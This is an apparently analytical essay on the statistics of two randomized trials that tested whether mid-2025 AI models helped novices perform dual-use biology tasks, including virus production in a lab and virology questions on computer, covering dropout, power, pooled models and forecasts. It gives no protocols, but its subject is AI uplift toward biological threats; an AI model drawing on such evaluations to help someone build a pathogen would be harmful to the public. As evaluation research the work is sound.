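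The usual correction for dropout divides 150 by 0.84, which gives about 179 people, or 1.2 times as many. That is enough if the analysis leaves out the people who fell short and their loss doesn't bias the comparison. An intention-to-treat analysis counts them as failures, which shrinks the gap between the groups to 0.84 of its size. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, and 0.84 squared is about 0.70. With the same amount of noise, the trial therefore needs about 150/0.70, or 214 people, which is 1.4 times as many.

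Extra failures also change the variance, so the factor depends on the success rate. It is about 1.4 when success rates are near 50%. At the rates the researchers planned for, 19% without AI and 40% with it, the factor is nearer 1.3, which gives about 194 people. When success is very rare, it falls towards 1.2. A designer who doesn't know the base rate would be safer using 1.4.

Dropout reduced this trial's statistical power much less than the unexpectedly low success rates at the core tasks did. If the participants who stayed had succeeded at the planned rates, counting 16% of each arm as failures would have lowered the power of a 153-person trial from about 91% to about 84%.

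### Cell culture: significant among completers only

On one task, cell culture, the difference between arms was statistically significant only when the analysis was limited to completers. Among all participants, 53 of 77 people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 controls (P = 0.059). Among completers, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 controls (P = 0.025).

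In each arm, two of the people who fell short had already succeeded at cell culture. Leaving out everyone who fell short removes those successes along with 11 failures from the AI arm and 10 from the control arm, which widens the gap from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

The second figure can't be assumed to be the real effect with the dilution removed, because AI could have influenced who stayed for the full eight weeks. Random assignment created groups of 77 and 76, and 64 people remained in each. For example, help from a chatbot might have kept some struggling participants coming in who would otherwise have quit, which would make the AI arm's completers look worse. If AI instead frustrated weak participants into leaving, its completers would look better.

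The completers' result also has problems of its own:

- The test was one-sided. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.05.
- Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.
- Completing the trial had little to do with using AI. A single recorded AI query or web search at any point was enough to meet the separate requirement for "engagement".

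Because of the third problem, the per-protocol analysis mostly measures the effect of AI access on participants who attended reliably. It doesn't isolate those who used AI heavily or well.

One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the p-value for all participants to about 0.04, so the two analyses are much closer than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The first figure does not show that AI was useless for cell culture.

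An exploratory analysis of how quickly people succeeded treated dropouts' outcomes as unknown from the day they left, a method called censoring, instead of counting them as failures. Measured over the first 53 days, people in the AI arm took an average of 33 days to succeed at cell culture and controls took 39, a significant difference (P = 0.02). Censoring assumes that the people who left would have succeeded at the same pace as those who stayed, which is probably too optimistic if people tend to leave because they are doing badly.

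Together these results are moderate evidence that AI helped with cell culture. The per-protocol p-value alone would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Putting bounds on the missing outcomes

Researchers can also check how much the missing outcomes could matter by calculating the result twice, once with all of them favouring AI and once with all of them favouring the control arm. If everyone had stayed, the result for these participants would have been between the two.

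If everyone who fell short without succeeding counts as unknown, cell culture has 11 unknown outcomes in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm.

| Treatment of people who fell short | With AI | Without AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful people count as failures | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 |
| Everyone who fell short is left out | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 |
| Unknown outcomes all favour AI | 64 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 27.9 |
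| Unknown outcomes all favour the controls | 53 of 77 | 52 of 76 | 0.4 |

Even under the least favourable assumption about missing outcomes, the AI arm is very slightly ahead. Dropout alone therefore can't explain the direction of the cell culture result. Chance still could, because the bounds account only for missing outcomes and each figure in the table has its own margin of error.

The same method is almost useless for the core tasks because the unknown outcomes outnumber the successes. Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without, while 25 outcomes are unknown. The difference between the groups could be anywhere from 17 percentage points in favour of the controls to 15.5 points in favour of AI. Even modest dropout can create this problem when success is rare.

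The extreme cases are also implausible, since they assume that everyone who left one arm would have succeeded and everyone who left the other would have failed. A more realistic check would assume the same chance of success for all the unknown outcomes in both arms. If that chance were 63%, the success rate among control participants who finished, the cell culture gap would be about 14 points, close to the main result. Researchers can try a range of such assumptions and report which ones would change their conclusion.

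### New models and new rules during the trial

The models available to the AI arm changed during the trial. Active Site gave participants access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so GPT-5 was available for at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five. METR counts four new frontier models launched while the trial was running.

Everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm is still fair. But the trial can't show how well GPT-5 would have helped a beginner from the first day. Comparing results before and after day 28 wouldn't show this either, because by then participants had weeks of practice and some had left.

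Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that providers guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. One of them, working on a cybersecurity trial, had noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. A fixed version would prevent this, but in an eight-week trial it would also keep participants from using newer models already available outside the laboratory. Active Site's approach was closer to ordinary use but gave less precise results about any one model.

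Early success at micropipetting was so low that on the second day the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on to cell culture and cloning. People who still hadn't met it by day ten could move on anyway. After the trial, but before learning who was in which arm, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had provided made the original target unrealistic.

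A long trial gives researchers time to notice that a task is too hard and fix it, whereas in a one-day trial most participants would fail before anything could be changed. But researchers might choose changes that favour one arm. In Active Site's trial, the rules applied equally to both arms, and the researchers did not know who was in which arm, which made favouritism much harder.

### Outside the laboratory

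Participants spent most of the eight weeks where the researchers couldn't watch them, so the researchers banned them from studying the tasks outside their sessions. The ban kept working hours similar across participants and gave the control group less reason to consult a chatbot at home. It also made the trial less realistic, because a motivated beginner would normally spend some evenings reading.

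Inside the laboratory, the control arm's laptops and phones blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The researchers had to rely on participants' honesty about AI use at home. When they asked the 76 controls whether they had used an AI tool during the study, 65 said never, two said once, and two said in up to a quarter of their sessions. The other seven did not answer.

If the four who admitted using AI had gained its full benefit, the measured gap would have shrunk by only about 5%. If the seven who didn't answer had also done so, it would have shrunk by about 14%. Light use would probably have shrunk it less. The answers may still understate AI use, because it would be surprising if 65 people, most of them science students, had avoided chatbots for every purpose all summer. Many may have thought the question covered only the laboratory tasks.

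Interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested holding an "amnesty" after a trial, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty, and removing the data of those who did. Removing their data would bring back the problem with analysing only completers, because the controls who cheat may be the ones struggling most.

Between weeks two and eight, participants in the AI arm became less confident that AI helped, while those in the control arm became more confident that it would. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

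The AI users may have been right to lose confidence. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. A trial lasting one afternoon would have recorded the participants' early optimism and given them little time to discover that the advice didn't work.

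## Why Active Site's null result was underpowered, and what it rules out

Only nine of the 153 participants in Active Site's trial succeeded at all three core tasks. Four were among the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five among the 76 without it (6.6%), so two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which means AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, made no difference, or multiplied it by about two and a half.

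The p-value was as high as 0.759 because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would have at least four of the nine successes by chance about three times in four.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports no significant difference between arms on any single task when all participants are included. The AI arm did better at micropipetting (82% against 78%), cell culture (69% against 55%), virus production (18% against 12%) and RNA quantification (10% against 7%), and slightly worse at molecular cloning (16% against 18%).

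The researchers acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They had designed it to have 90% power, so the plan must have gone wrong somewhere.

### How the researchers arrived at 150 people

The researchers used pilot simulations to estimate the success rate for each core task, with and without AI. They then had to work out how many people would succeed at all three tasks.

Instead of treating all three tasks as independent, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. For two yes-or-no outcomes with success rates p and q and correlation r, the chance of succeeding at both is:

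P(both) = pq + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

In the control arm, the expected success rates were 53% for cell culture and 42% for virus production. Their product is 0.223, and the correlation between the two tasks adds 0.099, so the expected probability of succeeding at both is 0.321. Multiplying by the expected rate for cloning, 58.5%, gives 18.8% for all three tasks.

The same steps give 39.4% for the AI arm, not the reported 40.4%. This difference would have changed the required sample from 75 people per arm to 82.

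To detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power, the researchers needed about 75 people per arm, or 150 in total. That figure assumes a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which is harder to pass, would have needed about 92 per arm.

### Where the plan failed

| Task | Planned success, without AI → with AI | Actual success, without AI → with AI | Actual risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
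| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The researchers planned for 53% of controls to succeed at cell culture, and almost exactly that share did. (They nevertheless write that the rate was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their plan.) But they overestimated the controls' success at cloning and virus production by a factor of more than three. They also expected AI to help most with cloning, but the AI arm did slightly worse at it than the controls.

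The plan also wrongly assumed that success at cloning was uncorrelated with success at the other two tasks, though this error worked in the trial's favour. With the actual success rates, the planning formula would predict about two finishers in each arm, but there were four and five. More people finished because those who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. Among controls, five of the nine who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning, compared with nine of the other 67.

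After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. They expressed the effect of AI as an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio of 2 means that AI doubles those odds. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17.4%. The trial had about 73% power to detect a tripling but only about 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three.

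The researchers took the base rate for this power calculation from the data but chose the effect sizes themselves, so it isn't the circular kind that Gan and CONSORT reject.

Even 36% power looks like an overestimate. The researchers had preregistered a z-test, but so few people succeeded that they switched to the stricter Fisher's exact test before learning who was in which arm. Recalculated with Fisher's test, power is roughly 25% for an odds ratio of 2 and a little under 60% for an odds ratio of 3.

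The researchers did not publish two other useful figures, but both follow from their data:

- With five successes among the controls, 13 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. That is more than three times as many as did.
- At a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need a little over 310 people per arm to have 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, even with a one-sided test. That is four times as many people as Active Site enrolled.

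The researchers suggest alternatives to recruiting more people. Future trials could run larger pilots to estimate the base rate, or give participants longer to finish, since both arms were still close to the floor on these tasks after eight weeks.

### Ratios and percentage points give different answers

An underpowered trial can still rule out some effects. Which effects Active Site's trial rules out depends on whether effects are measured as ratios or differences.

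The researchers planned for AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15 and to raise it by 21.6 percentage points. The trial cannot exclude a multiple of that size, because the confidence interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. It clearly excludes a 21.6-point rise, because the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9.

Both statements are true because so few people succeeded in either arm. When the base rate is 6.6%, even doubling it adds only 6.6 percentage points.

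In the AI arm, 4 of 77 participants succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 2% to 12.6%. This is by itself good evidence that most novices like these, using mid-2025 models, would not finish the three tasks in 156 hours.

The difference in percentage points is probably more useful than the ratio for estimating how many people could carry out a project. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, gives a rise of 15 points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Active Site's result rules out a rise that large, but not a doubling from 6.6% to about 13%, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

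The limit in percentage points also applies only to an eight-week trial. If most participants needed six months to finish, a trial that stopped after eight weeks would show a small gap even if AI made a large difference later.

### Pooling the five tasks

The primary endpoint reduces up to 156 hours of each participant's work to a single yes or no. To get more information from the same people, the researchers built a statistical model that used the results of all five tasks, which gave them 765 outcomes instead of 153.

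Active Site used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it with the data to give a probability for each effect. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the model and the prior are right.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, it estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 85.5%. (The primary result's confidence interval also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

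The raw risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because it pulled the estimated effect on each task towards the average for all five, and the AI arm did better on four of them. Cell culture contributed a lot because so many people succeeded at it. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another.

That assumption is debatable. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from AI, but it often gave them wrong answers about cloning. The data also provide little support for pooling information across tasks. The researchers compared four versions of their statistical model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Allowing for differences in skill between participants improved the score by more than 50 points. Pooling improved it by less than two, and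 each score had a standard error of about 16.

The pooled analysis was also post hoc. The researchers devised it after seeing that very few people had finished. Pooling was still sensible to try with so little data, but the other models they tried gave similar estimates overall and different ones for individual tasks, and a "typical" task is hard to define from five examples.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effect on the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This interval comes from a statistical model of the core tasks, but it appears directly after the raw success rates of 5% and 7%. A reader could easily assume that it was calculated from the counts behind those rates, which give an interval about 40% wider.

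The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to a single task, and the effect on a whole project could be larger. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of two independent tasks, it would quadruple the chance of succeeding at both. The model's limit of 2.35 accounts for this compounding, but only across the three core tasks. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project.

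### Counting the steps people reached

The researchers had planned from the start to record a milestone partway through each task. On this measure the AI arm was ahead at cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%), and level at virus production. None of these differences was significant.

In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at the full task but only ten reached the virus production milestone, so the milestone was not a halfway point. This was possible because the two criteria measured different things and the researchers had lowered the standard for full success.

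They then divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 smaller steps, starting with whether a participant had begun the task. More people in the AI arm completed 21 of the 22, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17, which matches the number of steps in the three core tasks.)

Twenty-one out of 22 is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the 22 results aren't independent. Anyone who reaches step five has already passed steps one to four, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. The same people also did all the tasks, so results on different tasks aren't independent either.

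An ordinal model handles the overlap between steps better, because it uses only the furthest step each person reached. The researchers fitted one to each task, and the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. These probabilities can be high even if the benefit is small. The researchers do not list the ordinal model among the analyses they specified in advance.

The model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. Cloning does not fit this assumption well, because the AI arm led at every step until the last, where it fell behind. If AI helped people start but not finish, an average across the steps would not show it.

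The step-by-step measure of progress also depended on how each step was defined. One cloning step required participants to request the correct materials, and 56 people in the AI arm passed it. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested a longer list that happened to include the right items. In their final attempts, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that wrong choices before the hands-on work stopped many people.

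### Measuring time to success

In an exploratory analysis of time to success, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (95% interval, one to eleven days). The researchers had specified this analysis before learning who was in which arm.

In the "six days sooner" figure, anyone still in the trial who had not succeeded by the end of the 53-day window counted as taking all 53 days. The difference therefore reflects both that more people in the AI arm succeeded and that some succeeded earlier. It does not mean that successful people in the AI arm were six days faster than successful controls. Combining the two effects makes the measure more sensitive than a count of successes, but it isn't separate confirmation of the cell culture result.

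Besides making an optimistic assumption about dropouts, the measure is limited because participants could work on several tasks at once. Someone might have been slow at cell culture because they were busy with cloning.

For the three core tasks together, the difference in completion time between the arms was 0.1 days, with an interval from 1.3 days sooner to 1.5 days later. The interval is narrow only because almost everyone in both arms counted as taking the full 53 days. Measuring completion time provides little information when hardly anyone finishes the task.

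### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the trial's results were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The exact gaps between the groups are uncertain because each group had so few people, but the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew.

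Active Site could have used these forecasts in planning if it had asked for them before the trial. The planning formula gives about 118 people per arm with the overall medians and about 280 with the superforecasters' medians. The second figure is far closer to what the trial turned out to need.

The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

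Parry and colleagues say in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 26 of 65 (40%) did. The change in the median also depends on which respondents are counted. A footnote gives the starting median as 0.3% for the 65 people who answered twice and 0.2% for all 77, so choosing a different group can move the median as much as the trial did.

### Did such an imprecise result justify a change?

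Righetti calls the result "very informative", partly because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The paper he co-wrote more cautiously states that the low success rates "limit informativeness". Both descriptions are right, but they concern different questions.

The result is strong evidence that fewer novices can finish the tasks with AI than the median forecast of 27%. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI arm would have been less than one in a million.

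The result is much less informative about how much AI multiplies the success rate. The median forecasts imply a multiple of 2.25. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is only about three times as likely if AI has no effect as if the multiple is 2.25. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the multiple of 2.25 a probability of about 24%, which is far from ruling it out.

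A modest reduction in estimated risk was reasonable, mainly because novices did worse than expected in both arms. The evidence that AI doesn't help them is too weak to justify much of the reduction.

In some later answers, the forecasters treated the result as more precise than it was. They predicted the success rate of an AI arm if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median answer was 7%, and half of the answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. In an arm of 77 people, five successes is the only result in that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance could easily produce anything from three to eight successes.

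The trial is also hard to apply to the survey's question about 2028, because it tested models from 2025. Its result should still apply to later models if novices failed because they lacked practical skill, but it will go out of date quickly if they failed because the models gave them bad advice. In an analysis published in November 2026, months after the second survey, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They think future trials could show a larger effect.

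The forecasters allowed for that possibility. If a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

### How the public read the result

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, counts the trial as one of the two most rigorous attempts yet to study AI biosecurity risk empirically. The praise is fair, since random assignment and blinded judges protect a trial against bias. But they don't make its estimates precise, and a rigorous trial's results can still be consistent with a wide range of effects.

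Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, reported that AI had provided no significant uplift and gave the counts of four and five, but not the confidence interval. Joe Torres, another senior author, told the newspaper the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Righetti said the fact that any novices synthesised a virus should not be dismissed.

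Active Site's null result is a reason to worry less about what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but it can't show that those models gave them no meaningful help. The participants who succeeded completed separate, simplified tasks with a harmless virus, using materials and equipment that the researchers provided, which is far short of making a dangerous virus from scratch.

The Hindustan Times also reported that people who relied heavily on chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. This result too was non-significant, with a wide interval. For cell culture, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). Participants chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions, so even a precise estimate would not have shown the effect of heavier use.

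The trial offers some evidence against the idea that laboratory skills are too hard to learn without a teacher. More than half of the controls succeeded at cell culture with only the internet, although it involves sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. The cell culture result supports this argument, but the results for cloning and virus production suggest that inexperience, bad advice or both still stopped most people in 2025.

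### Were novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics object that the trial tested the wrong group. Experts know what to ask an AI and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model long before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices benefit, the models may have been helping more capable people for years. They also point out that past attackers were often trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

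One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a mass scale. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. Novices would outnumber experts by 1,500 to one, so experts would be the larger danger only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

If novices had a 5% chance of success, as in the trial, that would be impossible. But a real project would be much harder than three separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, and nobody has measured a novice's chance of completing such a project. If a novice's chance were one in 100,000 and an expert's were one in ten, experts would be the larger danger even though there are fewer of them. The calculation also assumes that the wish to kill is equally common in both groups.

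The objection about timing is harder to answer. A trial with novices can show whether AI has made an attack possible for a very large group of people, but it gives little warning about people with more training. Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might gain more from AI. Righetti himself argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

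Experts would probably finish more often, which would help with statistical power. If 40% of them succeeded without AI and 60% with it, a one-sided test would need about 75 people per arm for 80% power. Active Site planned for the same number, but finding 150 trained biologists who can spare eight weeks would be much harder than finding 150 students in the summer.

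## Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based trial: what up to thirteen hours showed

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, led a computer-based trial published eight days after Active Site's laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. Those with AI did far better.

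### Fifty-seven people and about 450 answers

Ten of the 57 participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between AI and the internet alone from task to task and earned $28 an hour. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm, typically for a single long task, and paid them $50 an hour. Participants in the AI arm could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

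| Task set | Tasks × people per task | Answers | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 1 × 15 | 15 | 13 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 × 2 | 40 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 3 × 15 | 45 | 5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 × 1 | 18 | 4 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 × 2 | 120 | 90 minutes |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 × 2 | 80 | 90 minutes |
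| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 × 2 | 80 | 90 minutes |
| LAB-Bench | 28 × 2 | 56 | 90 minutes |

If these counts cover both arms, they total about 454 answers, and ten people gave 394 of them. About three-quarters of the answers had a 90-minute limit.

The thirteen hours were divided into two hours to read a scientific paper, then six parts with limits of one or two hours each. Participants could pause the timer for breaks, so the thirteen-hour limit applied to each participant's timed work, not to the length of a session. If everyone had used all their time, the trial would have taken about 1,240 participant-hours, roughly a twentieth of Active Site's maximum.

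Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people dropped out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a diagram that follows participants from enrolment to analysis, with a count and a reason for every exclusion. Dropout would matter most on the long tasks, where losing two or three people could change the result. The researchers do say that they stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early because a few participants had found its questions online.

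### Four times the odds of a correct answer

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and a little over 17% with AI, about three and a half times as high. At a base rate of 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI.

The AI arm scored higher on seven of the eight task sets. It averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5% for controls, and 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 10%. Controls scored so low partly because these tests require a person to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

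The coding results came from far fewer people. On one task the AI arm averaged 0.778 and the controls 0.167, consistent with seven successes among nine AI users and one among six controls. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04 for that split. Another coding task had a floor effect, as nobody in either arm scored at all, even with five hours.

### Why 39 answers are not 39 people

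The ten people who answered the written questions gave about 39 answers each. Because they worked both with and without AI, each served as their own control. A talented participant raises the score in both conditions, so talent largely cancels out. Averaging over many questions also reduces the effect of luck.

But someone who asks a chatbot poor questions will probably do so every time. More answers from that person make the estimate of how much AI helps them more precise, but add very little information about how much it helps anyone else.

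A mixed-effects model is a statistical method that allows for this. It estimates the average effect of AI while also estimating how much people and questions vary around the average. Zhang and colleagues set out a model of this kind for their analysis of participants' written comments. In words, it is:

score = average for the task set and arm + the person's general level + the person's own response to AI + the question's difficulty + chance

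The third term applies only to answers given with AI. It allows AI to help some people more than others, and it limits the gain from collecting more answers.

Suppose AI raises accuracy from 5% to 17% on average, but the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average gain, which measures its uncertainty, would then be roughly:

| Design | Total answers | Standard error |
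|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 40 answers each | 400 | 4.4 points |
| 10 people, 80 answers each | 800 | 3.8 points |
| 20 people, 40 answers each | 800 | 3.1 points |
| 10 people, unlimited answers | unlimited | 3.2 points |

Ten people with 40 answers each give about as much precision as 194 people with one answer each. But twenty people with 40 answers each would give slightly more precision than ten people answering an unlimited number of questions. With so few people, it is also hard to estimate how much they differ, and a model's confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

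The effect on accuracy is large enough to remain clear despite these doubts. If each arm gave 60 answers on the Virology Capabilities Test and all the answers were independent, the gap between the arms would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Even if repeated answers doubled the variance, it would still be about 2.5.

Alternating also has weaknesses. The order was predictable instead of random, and what a participant learned from AI on one task could help on the next task, done without AI. That would make the measured effect too small.

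Some of the trial's other figures are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised the share of responses expressing gratitude by 45 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with their descriptive table, where only about 10% of the AI arm expressed gratitude even once. Models of this kind can become unstable when an outcome is rare and there are few participants.

The finding that 89.6% of AI users had no difficulty with the models' safeguards comes from the same table. The table lists 57 participants, but its percentages fit only totals of 77 for the AI arm and 68 for the control arm. The researchers may have counted each participant once per task set. The 89.6% is the share of AI users whose comments didn't mention any difficulty, which is weaker evidence than asking them directly.

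### What a shorter limit would have found

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. The AI arm's scores rose over time on most task sets, including World Class Biology, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and one of the coding tasks, while the controls' scores stayed largely flat. Scale AI says in its summary that the AI arm's advantage generally persisted and often grew.

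A shorter time limit would therefore usually have produced a smaller effect, but probably not a null result. On the three tests that asked people to select several statements, the AI arm's answers were closer to correct at every checkpoint, including the first.

The paper charts the scores at each checkpoint but doesn't list them, so the half-hour scores in this example are hypothetical. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the final scores were 41% with AI and 10% without. Suppose that after half an hour the AI arm had reached only 25%, while the controls were already at 10%. With one answer per person, a trial would need about 28 people per arm to detect the final gap with 80% power, and about 103 per arm to detect the half-hour gap. Stopping at half an hour would then reduce power as much as losing almost three-quarters of the participants.

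The checkpoints may also exaggerate how badly people would do in a short trial. Someone with six hours available may spend the first half-hour reading before guessing at the 30-minute checkpoint, but would hurry if 30 minutes were the limit.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. The AI arm's scores fell slightly over time and finished at 0.534, against 0.582 for the controls. The test's six parts came in a fixed order, so the fall may only mean that the later parts were harder. The AI arm did better on part four, the controls did better on parts two, three and five, and the arms were level on part one.

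Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and didn't have to search for it. That is plausible, but with 15 people the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so this is another underpowered null result. The result is also hard to reconcile with Scale AI's statement that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, since this was the longest task.

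Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline, but some of their lead may have come from having more time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%, the novices had up to 90 minutes.

### People who stopped early

Participants stopped when their time ran out or when they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. How long they worked therefore depended partly on whether they had AI. Those who stayed longer may have been more persistent or had harder questions.

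Zhang and colleagues plot final scores against submission times, with a fitted line for each arm. The plot shows whether people who took longer scored higher, but not why. The researchers also don't say whether the averages at later checkpoints include people who had already finished.

If the average includes only people who are still working, scores can appear to rise when nobody has improved. Suppose two of ten people have the right answer after half an hour, and five of the other eight then give up. The score among those still working rises from 20% to 40%. It is fairer to keep each person's submitted answer in the average until the time limit. This is easier to justify here than in a laboratory trial, because a person who stops early has still given a final answer.

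Participants were also poor judges of when they had finished. Answers they rated as 100% certain scored only about 0.45 on average with AI and 0.35 without it. Some participants probably stopped early with wrong answers they could have corrected.

Using AI can affect persistence. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI skipped 6% of test questions, compared with 1% of controls. Exclusions had left 85 people in the AI arm and 83 in the control arm, so the researchers removed the two lowest-scoring AI users and found that the imbalance didn't explain the results. Zhang and colleagues could have run a similar check to see how much their curves depend on the people who stopped early.

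*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting results both with and without an adjustment for time. But if AI lets people finish easy questions quickly, the AI users who work for three hours will mostly be those with hard questions, and comparing them with controls who also worked for three hours would understate AI's benefit. To measure the effect of extra hours, researchers would have to randomly assign different time limits.

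### Why the laboratory result was so different

Active Site found no significant effect with models of roughly the same generation. Its estimate was imprecise, but chance probably does not fully explain the difference between the two trials' results. The confidence interval for Active Site's risk ratio ends at 2.62, while the computer-based trial's interval, converted to a risk ratio, starts at about 2.4. A rough calculation suggests that if the true ratios were equal, chance would produce estimates this far apart only about one time in fifty.

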